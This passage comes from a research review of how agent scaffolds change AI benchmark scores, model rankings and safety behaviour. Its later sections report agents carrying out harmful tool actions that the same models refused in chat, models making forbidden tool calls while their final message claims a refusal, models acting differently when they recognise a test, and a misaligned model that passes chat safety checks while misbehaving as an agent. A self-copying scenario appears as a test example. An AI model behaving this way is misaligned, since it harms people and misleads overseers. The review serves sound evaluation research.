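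Gundlach and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's public data, which by then covered 18 models. They plotted accuracy against cost for each scaffold and found that, in the strongest cases, moving from the generalist to a specialist scaffold gave the same accuracy for about one hundredth of the cost. They compared this with the price of running models at a fixed level of performance, which falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving would be worth about two years of progress. The plots show the best results each scaffold achieved with any model, so they may be comparing different models, such as a cheap one in the specialist scaffold and an expensive one in the generalist. That would explain how the specialist scaffolds could cost more in most of Kapoor's comparisons and still be far cheaper at a given accuracy.

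Gundlach and colleagues also used a regression to estimate whether models or scaffolds account for more of the variation in results. They first transformed each accuracy *p* into

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 94% to 95% counts nearly five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Their baseline regression was

logit(accuracy) = benchmark effect + β · ln(cost) + error

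and had an adjusted *R*² of 0.519. In other words, the benchmark and the amount spent explained about half of the variation, after a correction for the number of variables. The researchers then ran the regression twice more, once with an added term for each model and once with an added term for each scaffold. The scaffold terms increased the explained share by more than the model terms did.

This doesn't show that the choice of scaffold matters more than the choice of model. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, usually alongside the same generalist. Their terms mainly measure how far each specialist scored above or below that generalist, and the researchers acknowledge that a different baseline would have changed the results. A specialist's term can also fit its one benchmark closely, while a model's term has to fit every benchmark the model ran on, even if the model is good at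 science and poor at web navigation.

The cost variable probably also absorbs some of the variation in scores that is due to the models. Prices on the leaderboard ranged from $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 for Claude Opus 4.1, so a run's cost depends a good deal on which model produced it. Differences between models would also have explained much more of the variation if the sample had included a few very old models.

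Gundlach and colleagues also checked, without relying on the regression, whether models kept their order when the scaffold changed. They largely did on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but on GAIA any two models had only about a 58% chance of staying in the same order, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Even when both scaffolds provide tools, a ranking from one may be a poor guide to the ranking in the other.

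### Similar pass rates at different costs

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment. They tested two models in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. The instructions were nearly the same in all three scaffolds, but each kept its own tools and way of managing context.

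| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds. With 50 tasks, even that difference is borderline statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 18 points. Token counts, including tokens used on failed tasks, differed by a factor of about 40 between Goose and OpenCode.

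Much of that factor may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's figures work out to only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for an agent that resends its instructions and the record of its work to the model every turn. This suggests that Goose's total omits most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible contributor but regard the fortyfold ratio as robust because Goose does report a total. A safer comparison is between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose totals both include repeated text that the provider has stored. Those totals differ by a factor of 1.4 for Qwen and 1.8 for MiniMax.

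Vats and Golev cite a result from the related Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which Claude Opus 4.5 used about 65 times as many input tokens in one scaffold as in another, while its scores differed by 5.7 points. So the fortyfold figure for Goose might be right, but confirming it would require the same counting method for every scaffold.

Scaffolds with similar pass rates can also fail in different ways. Vats and Golev sorted the failed attempts by cause and found that the agent had accepted a plausible but incorrect solution in 14 of OpenHands-SDK's 100 attempts, but in none of Goose's or OpenCode's. A user who can't easily check the work would care about that difference, even though the scaffolds solved about the same number of tasks.

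Averages can also hide differences between types of task. On tasks that required writing a new program from scratch, agents in OpenHands-SDK succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 38% in each of the other two scaffolds. There were only eight such tasks, so the gap is more a reason to run a larger experiment than a reliable estimate.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Opus 5 gained 53 points on Chartography over a baseline in which it could only look at the chart. In METR's comparison, the baseline already had a command line and a loop, so Claude Code and Codex had much less to add. The leaderboard's generalist scaffold also had tools, and Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the scaffolds they studied would have looked "amazing" next to a baseline without tool calls. But even a baseline with a loop can leave a lot of room for improvement,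 as Terminus 2 did for both models in *SWE-Test*.

Scores also depend on whether the scaffold was designed for the test. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. The higher score was another team's leaderboard entry rather than part of a controlled comparison, so it is hard to say exactly what produced the extra 29 points. The best scaffolds of that time typically gave the model more computation or more tools, and they often had separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing test cases and trying again. The researchers therefore made one forecast from their simple scaffold alone and another that included the best public results. Opus 5 has since scored 96.0% on the same benchmark.

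Help of this kind can be as small as a brief instruction. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Opus 5 lost points at its highest effort settings because it changed more code than the task required. Anthropic found that briefly telling it to stay within the scope of the task restored its performance on most of the affected tasks, although the published score was measured without that instruction. A tester might reasonably count this improvement as part of what the model can do. The case is weaker for gains from a scaffold full of detailed advice about one benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialist scaffolds in their data may not work well on other tasks. METR tested general-purpose scaffolds, as did Vats and Golev, so both studies had less opportunity to find gains from benchmark-specific advice.

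Studies of token use and studies of accuracy can also give different impressions of the same scaffolds, because an inefficient scaffold may reach the same answer as an efficient one if the budget is large enough. Suppose one scaffold needs 50,000 tokens for a task and another needs 500,000. Both would finish within METR's budget of 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5. With a limit of 100,000, only the first would finish, so the difference in token use would lead to a difference in accuracy.

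Spending more can still raise a score slightly. Anthropic ran a pre-release configuration of Opus 5 on the web-research test BrowseComp as a team of ten agents that could message one another. The team scored 93.6%, 3.1 points higher than the best single agent. Anthropic estimated that the team was also 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, but it cost more. The scaffold's effect on accuracy was small, but a user waiting for the answer might well consider its effect on speed large.

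## Do stronger models depend less on their scaffolds?

Experiments published in 2026 contain some evidence that newer models need less help from their scaffolds, and some that stronger models gain more from a good one. If newer models needed less help, model-only evaluations would miss less with each generation, and a ReAct loop might soon be enough to show what a model can do, but if stronger models gained more, the elicitation gap would grow.

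### Why the dependence might shrink or grow

Much of a scaffold is procedure, such as instructions to make a plan, check the answer and try again. A strong model may do all of this unprompted. In the spreadsheet example, a better model might have noticed the currency column when it first printed the headings, leaving the rater nothing to correct. A strong model with a command line can also write its own tools. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) links this expectation to Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, which emphasises the long-term value of general methods that use growing computing power.

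The earlier error-correction calculation shows how a scaffold's benefit could shrink as models improve. A check after each step raised success on a 50-step task from 8% to 70% for a model that gets 95% of steps right. For a model that gets 99.9% of steps right, the same check raises success from 95.1% to 99.5%, so it adds about 4 percentage points instead of 62.

But people also give stronger models longer tasks. Over 1,000 steps, the 99.9% model succeeds 37% of the time without the check and 90% with it. The scaffold again adds more than 50 percentage points, so whether stronger models rely less on their scaffolds depends partly on whether the tasks stay the same.

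Scaffolds provide access as well as procedure, and even a very capable model can't read an inbox unless the scaffold connects it to one. A stronger model may also get more out of the same connection, because a model that writes faulty programs can do little with a command line, and one that can't find the relevant note gains little from a large store of them.

Developers can also train a model inside a particular scaffold. The model attempts tasks with that scaffold's tools, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model may adapt to details such as tool names or the file-editing format, and might then do worse in a scaffold with different conventions. METR had this possibility in mind when it cautioned that it had tested GPT-5 in the Codex scaffold, not the GPT-5-Codex model.

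Published scores rarely help measure this effect. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) points out that EVMBench, a test of security work on smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), generally ran each model in its own developer's scaffold, with only one test in a different scaffold. A high score could come from a strong model, a good scaffold or a close fit between them. The large gains that Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max made in their developers' scaffolds could have the same three explanations. A direct test would train two copies of one model in different scaffolds and run each copy in both.

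### Starace's experiment on GAIA

Starace preregistered the GAIA experiment, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. One hypothesis was that the three flagship models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5, would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold than mid-tier models. The experiment also tested two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

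Each model ran in ReAct, in the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater, and in a scaffold that plans once and then executes. In the third scaffold, the model writes a detailed plan without using tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. No rater sends the plan back for revision. The models made three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. Of the 6,255 scheduled attempts, 5,907 finished.

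The table gives accuracy at Level 2 and the spread between the best and worst scaffolds at both levels. It leaves out attempts that ended in the web-fetching error mentioned earlier.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Spread, Level 2 | Spread, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points | 25 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points | 13 points |
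| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points | 3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points | 6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points | 4 points |

At Level 1, the flagships varied less than the two smaller models, as predicted. At Level 2, Opus varied more than any other model. A regression on both levels together confirmed that the scaffolds affected some models more than others. Moving from ReAct to the planner, actor and rater multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 3.3 for Opus and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. Starace concluded that the prediction had failed and that the elicitation gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve.

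That conclusion depends heavily on Opus, because Gemini and GPT-5.5 varied less than both smaller models even at Level 2. GPT-5.5 may have been barely sensitive to the choice of scaffold, since noise alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of its three scores, and none of the differences between pairs of scaffolds was statistically significant.

The size of the Opus result is also uncertain. The web-fetching error affected only the Claude models, and only in the two scaffolds that plan first. If the affected attempts count as failures, the spread for Opus at Level 2 falls from 28 points to 14. With a working tool, the spread would probably have been between these figures, because the error arose in long attempts, and questions that take long attempts are likely to be harder than average.

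Another problem is that the ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Starace therefore regards the comparison between the other two as the one that isolates the effect of how the work is organised. At Level 2, those two scaffolds differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. With the same tools, then, the stronger Claude models depended less on how the scaffold organised the work.

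Much of the gain for Opus may therefore have come from the search tool, which would fit the idea that strong models benefit less from procedures and more from good tools. But the experiment didn't vary tools and procedures separately. It also used each provider's own search service where one was available, so differences between the model families may partly come from the search services.

Reasoning was also off for every model, although the preregistration had called for it to be on. Starace turned it off because costs were unpredictable in pilot runs. A model that reasons at length before acting may already do some of the planning and checking that the scaffolds supplied, so the scaffolds might have added less with reasoning on.

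Starace offers two explanations for the small spread at Level 1 and the large one at Level 2. Opus may have had little room to improve on the easier questions, where it scored over 80% in every scaffold, or a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The calculation with 50 and 1,000 steps produces the same pattern without any change in the model.

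The scaffold sometimes hurt Haiku's performance. At Level 1, Haiku answered 46% of questions correctly in ReAct but only 23% when it planned once and then executed the plan. It may have written poor plans and then followed them. A supplied procedure can lower a weak model's score even if it would not lower a stronger model's.

The LessWrong forum post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* found that Terminal-Bench scores differed by 22 points between two scaffolds for Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 8 between two scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3-Coder-480B, which is not the strongest model in that comparison, varied by only 6 points across three scaffolds. These figures are weak evidence of any trend because the models didn't all run in the same scaffolds.

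### One instruction and one reset rule

Rodionov tested much smaller changes to a scaffold, mainly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive visual puzzles in which the agent has to work out the rules of each game by playing it. An agent built on Codex played the 25 public games. Its score depended on how many levels it completed and how few actions it needed compared with a reference number.

The baseline agent was told to continue until it had completed its task. A second version was told to stop and report back whenever it met a problem or was unsure how to proceed. A short script then resumed the same conversation, without anyone reading the report. It reminded the model of its goal and suggested rereading the description of the environment if necessary. The script would have done the same for the baseline agent, but the new instruction encouraged the model to return to the script when it had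 difficulty.

For comparison, Rodionov ran a specialised agent from an earlier study. It sorts observations by level and attempt, requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works, and uses a script for restarts. It contains no additional rules or solutions. The general agent had the information and tools to organise its work in the same way.

A fourth agent added only one of these features to the version that stops and reports. The environment description already told every agent to reset the game after losing, but the fourth agent's script reset the game itself, and its prompt forbade the model to do so.

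| Model and reasoning setting | Baseline | Stops and reports | Also has scripted resets | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57% | 34.86% | 45.92% | 53.19% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45% | 52.36% | 61.44% | 71.11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.81% | 77.33% | 84.59% | 92.24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.59% | 90.96% | 93.31% | 97.85% |

The new instruction raised the score by 1.37 to 7.29 points. Scripted resets then closed about 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to the specialised agent. Even a model that scored about 90% had not fully used a rule it had already received.

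The specialised agent's lead over the version of the general agent that stops and reports fell from about 18 points with GPT-5.5 to 7 points with GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, so the stronger model depended less on the specialised scaffold when measured in points. But with the stronger model, the general agent was only 9 points short of 100%, so an 18-point lead was no longer possible. The specialised scaffold closed 28% of the general agent's gap to 100% with the weakest configuration and 76% with the strongest. Tests on harder games, where the strongest configuration scores well below 100%, would show more clearly whether its dependence on the scaffold had fallen.

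Extra computation may explain part of these gains. Rodionov compared the agents' use of weighted tokens, counting output in full, new input at one sixth and stored input at one sixtieth. On ARC-AGI-3, the version that stops and reports used 2% to 52% more weighted tokens than the baseline. The specialised agent used 4.5 times as many as that version with GPT-5.5 at the high setting, and about 1.5 times as many with GPT-5.6 Sol at the maximum setting. In all four configurations, agents that used more weighted tokens scored higher.

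The mechanism is plausible, because a model that writes a report and then returns to the problem does more reasoning just when it is stuck. But success can also raise cost, since an agent that reaches later levels plays more of the game. Higher spending also does not always go with a higher score. The baseline agent with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19 points higher at the maximum setting than at extra high, and cost slightly less. To measure how much of the scaffold's effect comes from computation, Rodionov would have to give all the agents equal budgets.

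Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3, so results on other tests are better evidence that it works generally. On AGI Maze, a set of labyrinth games, it raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.23 points. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.50 points to a gain of 2.25. Each average comes from only two or three runs of the full test, and Rodionov doesn't claim statistical significance.

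In a second experiment on AGI Maze, the agents played seven tutorial mazes with visible maps before the maze that counted, and kept their conversation and files throughout. With GPT-5.5, both general agents did worse after the tutorials, by as much as 8.5 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model, both did better by a little over 2 points at the extra-high setting, while at the maximum setting one did slightly better and the other slightly worse. So the stronger model coped better with the conversation and files kept from the tutorials, although it gained little from them.

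### Do models keep their order when the scaffold changes?

A user choosing between models may not need exact scores if the better model stays ahead in every scaffold. One reason to expect this is that the model usually matters more than the scaffold. Rodionov cites *Exgentic*, in which Bandel and colleagues ran five agent architectures with five models on six benchmarks, without tailoring the agents to each test. Among closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation than the choice of architecture. Two models could still switch order when the scaffold changes.

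In Starace's Level 2 results, the order of the three flagship models depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 led in ReAct, Opus 4.7 led with the planner, actor and rater, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led when the model planned once and then executed. If attempts that hit the web-fetching error count as failures, GPT-5.5 overtakes Opus in the second scaffold, but Gemini still leads in the third. The two smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, came fourth and last in all three scaffolds, however the errors are counted.

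*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also found that model rankings changed with the scaffold on a small customer-service test. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another and came last in ReAct. Sonnet's and Haiku's scores differed by only one task in three of the four scaffolds, so much of the reordering could be due to chance.

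Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested the question on a larger scale with data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They defined inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same *n* tasks:

reliability = (*M* + *T*/*n*) / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *F* + *E*/*n*)

*M* is the variance due to differences between models that persist across scaffolds. *T* is the variance from some models being better at particular tasks, *F* is the variance from some models suiting particular scaffolds, and *E* is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means that both scaffolds rank the models identically, and a value near 0 means that one ranking is almost useless for predicting the other. As the number of tasks grows, the formula approaches *M*/(*M* + *F*). If *M* and *F* are equal, adding tasks cannot raise the reliability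 above 0.5.

The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Even so, a ranking of models from one scaffold is more reliable on some benchmarks than on others. This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of SciCode with GAIA.

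Using the same data, Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably fixed pairs of model and scaffold would keep their order on new tasks of the same kind. Reliability was very high, between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to choosing a finished agent even if it is a poor guide to choosing a model for a different scaffold.

This distinction also explains a result that seems to suggest the opposite. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that rankings remain stable when the scaffold changes, even though predictions of exact scores get worse. To make benchmarks cheaper to run, the study chose a subset of tasks using agents in some scaffolds, then checked whether that subset ranked agents in another scaffold in the same order as the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, about 90% of pairs of agents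 were in the right order.

Ndzomga was therefore comparing a short test with a long test of the same agents. If model A beat model B in one scaffold and lost to it in another, a good subset of tasks would reproduce both results, and the method would count as a complete success. The finding is useful for saving money on evaluations, but it doesn't show that models keep their order when their scaffold changes.

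*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) offers more direct support for stable rankings. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, the typical model's scores varied by 15.6 points across scaffolds, but an equation in which each scaffold adds a fixed number of points, whatever the model, accounted for 98.9% of the variation in scores among 20 combinations of model and scaffold. If that equation were right, changing the scaffold would never change the models' ranking, and strong and weak models would gain the same amount from a better scaffold. But with ten scaffolds and seven models, the equation has 16 adjustable numbers to fit only 20 scores, so a close fit is weak evidence that it is right.

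Testing on more tasks would do little to resolve this. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online Mind2Web. When the uncertainty comes mainly from how well each model fits its scaffold, testers would learn more by running the same models in more scaffolds.

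## Does a model that answers safely also act safely as an agent?

Developers also test a model's propensities, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime, flatters users or relies on stereotypes. They mostly do this by asking the model questions and grading its answers. An agent built on the same model can also act on requests, so its behaviour might not match those answers.

### The argument against questionnaires

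In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a model which action is right or what it would do. One item from TrustLLM, a widely cited collection, makes the model a babysitter with two options. It can expose the child to something potentially lethal, or keep the child safe and entertained as the parents instructed. The argument against such tests has four premises:

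1. Questionnaire tests infer how a model will behave in use from its answers about hypothetical situations.
2. When people use the model in agents, this inference needs scaffold-generalization, the assumption that a model's answers about a situation predict what an agent built on it would do there.
3. Agents differ from bare models in their inputs, their outputs, their continued interaction with an environment and their internal processing.
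4. Nobody has shown that the answers still predict behaviour despite these differences.

Safe answers to a questionnaire don't support the inference that a model will act safely as an agent. This criticism doesn't apply to researchers who use a questionnaire only to find out whether a model can predict human moral judgements, and it doesn't rule out questionnaires about risks that arise in chat itself.

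One example in the paper shows how much the inputs can differ. In the questionnaire version, a short prompt tells a model that it works inside an AI company, that the company will retire its weights tomorrow in favour of a version with more safety training, and that it has the access it needs to copy itself in secret, then asks whether it would do so. The agent instead receives the jumble of office chat, email and files described earlier. The only relevant item is a cheerful email about an upgrade, and nothing in it mentions copying or asks for a decision. The agent would have to work out that the email was about its own replacement before it could face the dilemma.

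A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made actions, whereas an agent builds its actions from small steps that may each look harmless. An agent's later steps also depend on the results of earlier ones, while a questionnaire ends after one reply. A scaffold may also prompt the model to plan, and may store notes that affect what the model does much later.

These four differences are real, but they overlap as reasons for doubt, because earlier events and stored plans can affect the network only through its later inputs. If a tester copied an agent's complete record into a prompt, the model would assign the same probabilities to the next action as it would inside the agent. A questionnaire mainly lacks realistic input and the option of replying with an action. Different input may not change the behaviour either, since a model might decline to copy itself both when answering a questionnaire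 and when acting as an agent.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young therefore consider what could make scaffold-generalization true. One possibility is that a model processes a description of a situation in the same way as the situation itself, but they cite evidence that recent models can often recognise a test and behave differently in one. Another is that a model predicts its own behaviour well. But small changes in wording often change a model's answer, and if a model gives opposite answers to two descriptions of the same scenario, at least one answer is a wrong prediction.

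Some of their other evidence is less relevant. For example, they cite the gain on the Game of 24, but a scaffold that helps a model solve puzzles hasn't necessarily changed what it tends to do. They also concede that the question is still empirical. Their argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who uses a questionnaire to vouch for an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent would behave worse.

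### Refusals in chat and with tools

Refusals are relatively easy to compare because a tester can send the same harmful request to a model in chat and to an agent. The argument calls for a slightly different test, of whether a model's predictions about its behavior match what it does, and a refusal in chat is behavior rather than a prediction. Still, if even refusals don't carry over to agents, answers about imaginary situations are unlikely to be a better guide.

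Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), who created the AgentHarm benchmark and found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out in an agent scaffold. They also cite Kumar and colleagues (2025), who reported similar results for agents that control a web browser. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, although the model refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts in that experiment, so the figure doesn't show how much the browser contributed. GPT-4o is also an old model.

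Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, divided the change from chat to agent into steps. They gave AgentHarm's harmful requests to eight open-weight models under four conditions. The models first answered in ordinary chat, then with a system prompt that encouraged tool use but no tools. In the third condition, they could see the relevant tools but were told to reply in words, and in the fourth, they were told to carry out the request with the tools.

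| Model | Refusals in chat | Agent-style prompt, no tools | Tools visible, reply in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
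| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

The agent-style prompt alone had little effect on refusals, and some models refused slightly more often with it. Refusal rates fell by 6 to 39 points compared with chat when the models could see the tools. They fell further when the models were also instructed to use the tools, for a total drop of 15.5 to 84.4 points. Chat results also did not reliably predict which models would refuse most often as agents. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B had nearly the same refusal rate in chat, but their rates differed by 68 points when they were instructed to use the tools.

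The exact sizes of the differences between conditions are less certain because the scoring method also changed. Another language model judged the chat replies, while in the conditions with tools, software checked whether the model had called the functions that the harmful task required. The researchers also switched off reasoning where they could, and a model that reasons before it acts might notice more of the harmful requests.

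Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, asked how often a refusal in chat failed to carry over for the same underlying request. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools such as one for changing a student's grade. Fixed rules then checked every tool call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data. For each model, the researchers calculated

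divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

Divergence ranged from 9.8% to 51.9% across five open-weight models. It is calculated only over requests that the model refused in chat, so refusing few requests there doesn't in itself raise the figure. But a model can score low by rarely using tools. Command R 7B had the lowest divergence, but it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

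Some of the divergence may come from the change in wording, because the versions with tools named specific tools and the chat versions did not. When the system prompt included explicit safety reminders, divergence fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

A model can even refuse a request and act on it in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools for handling patient records, company finances and similar material. In some runs, the model made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message, so a tester who read only that message would have recorded a refusal.

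This still happened 219 times when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, which is roughly 5% of the harmful runs with that prompt. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used adversarial techniques, so the percentage is not an estimate for ordinary use. The experiment does show that what a model writes and what it does can differ in newer commercial models too. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports more violations when tools were available, even for prompts that the model fully refused in a text-only setting.

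Two benchmarks that Cartagena and Teixeira cite come closer to testing whether a model's judgements predict an agent's conduct. PropensityBench found a gap between the knowledge models professed and the tools they chose. In ODCV-Bench, agents were under pressure to meet performance targets, and models recognised their own actions as unethical in up to 93.5% of cases. The models might have answered a questionnaire about those actions correctly without their answers predicting what the agents did.

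### Training in chat and training with tools

The gap may exist partly because developers have mostly trained models to be safe in text. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that this method assumes good behaviour learned from short exchanges will persist when the model runs in an agent, an assumption much like scaffold-generalization.

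MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied standard safety training to a model that was already misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers didn't want. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. This is stronger evidence than a difference between two test scores, because the training changed the behaviour that the chat tests measured but left much of the problem elsewhere. However, because the model was misaligned before the training, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary safety training fails in this way.

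Safety training can also take place in an agentic setting. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), one model chose actions, a second simulated their results, and a third scored the agent separately for safety and helpfulness. The requests were incomplete rather than malicious, so the agent could cause harm by guessing what the user wanted. After safety training, the models became much safer. Giving a model tools therefore does not inevitably lead to the poor results seen elsewhere.

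Training a model to behave well in one agent scaffold may still not be enough. Customers can connect the model to scaffolds its developer has never seen, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that the good behaviour would have to carry over to all of them.

### Safety benchmarks in three scaffolds

The study that seems to conflict most with these findings is a preregistered experiment by Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, whose current version dates from October 2026. It tested six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick) on four sets of questions:

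- BBQ tests for social bias. A passage might mention an old and a young job applicant and ask which of them struggled with the computer. If the passage doesn't say, the safe answer is that nobody can tell.
- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test describes a user's background and opinions, then checks whether the model simply agrees with them.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which the study combined, check whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound suspicious.

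Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function that covered only the prompt. In the second, a critic reviewed the model's answer for safety and accuracy, and the model could revise it once. The third, map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, sent them to separate calls of the same model and combined the results.

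Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9% were safe when the models answered directly. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin Gringras set in advance for treating two configurations as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Opus 4.6 was both the main model Gringras used to build the testing software and one of the models tested. Leaving it out reduces the loss under map-reduce to 5.6 points, so the result doesn't depend on that model alone. Gringras recommends that an independent team repeat the experiment with software built in another way, but none has yet done so.

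### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Most of the questions were multiple choice, but map-reduce usually didn't pass the choices to the calls that handled the subtasks. For the question about the job applicants, one call might summarise the passage and another might decide who struggled with the computer. Neither would receive "cannot be determined" as an option. The final call would receive the original question and all its options, but also an answer that already named one of the applicants.

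Gringras checked for this by recording the inputs at each stage. Signs of answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the step that split the question into sub-questions, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the sub-questions.

To test whether the missing options caused the lower scores, Gringras added them to each of those inputs and ran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions again on five models. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 in the original map-reduce scaffold. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek and Mistral recovered about two thirds, and GPT-5.2 recovered 40%. Llama 4, which had fallen from 158 to 143, stayed at 143.

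The missing options therefore probably explain much of the loss for most of the models, but not all of it. The new inputs also told the model to consider the options, so the comparison changed two things at once. Another disadvantage of the original scaffold was that each call saw only its own sub-question, which might omit facts needed for a good answer.

A separate experiment measured how much the question format matters even without splitting up the question. Five models answered 220 matched questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. Pooled over direct answers and a scaffold in which every call saw the full question, the scores were:

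| Test | Multiple choice | Own words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (independent answers) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

The format can also change which model looks safest. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored highest in multiple choice (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6), but Opus scored highest on free-text answers (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). Some of these differences may come from the grading, because software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while another language model graded the free-text answers.

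This partly supports the argument against questionnaires, since a score that changes by up to 20 points with the format is an uncertain measure of a tendency even without an agent. It also complicates the explanation for map-reduce. On BBQ, models did better without answer options when they saw the full question, yet map-reduce raised DeepSeek's share of biased choices on ambiguous questions from 2.7% to 28.9%. Removing the options seems to do harm mainly when combined with map-reduce's other changes.

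### Opposite changes on sycophancy

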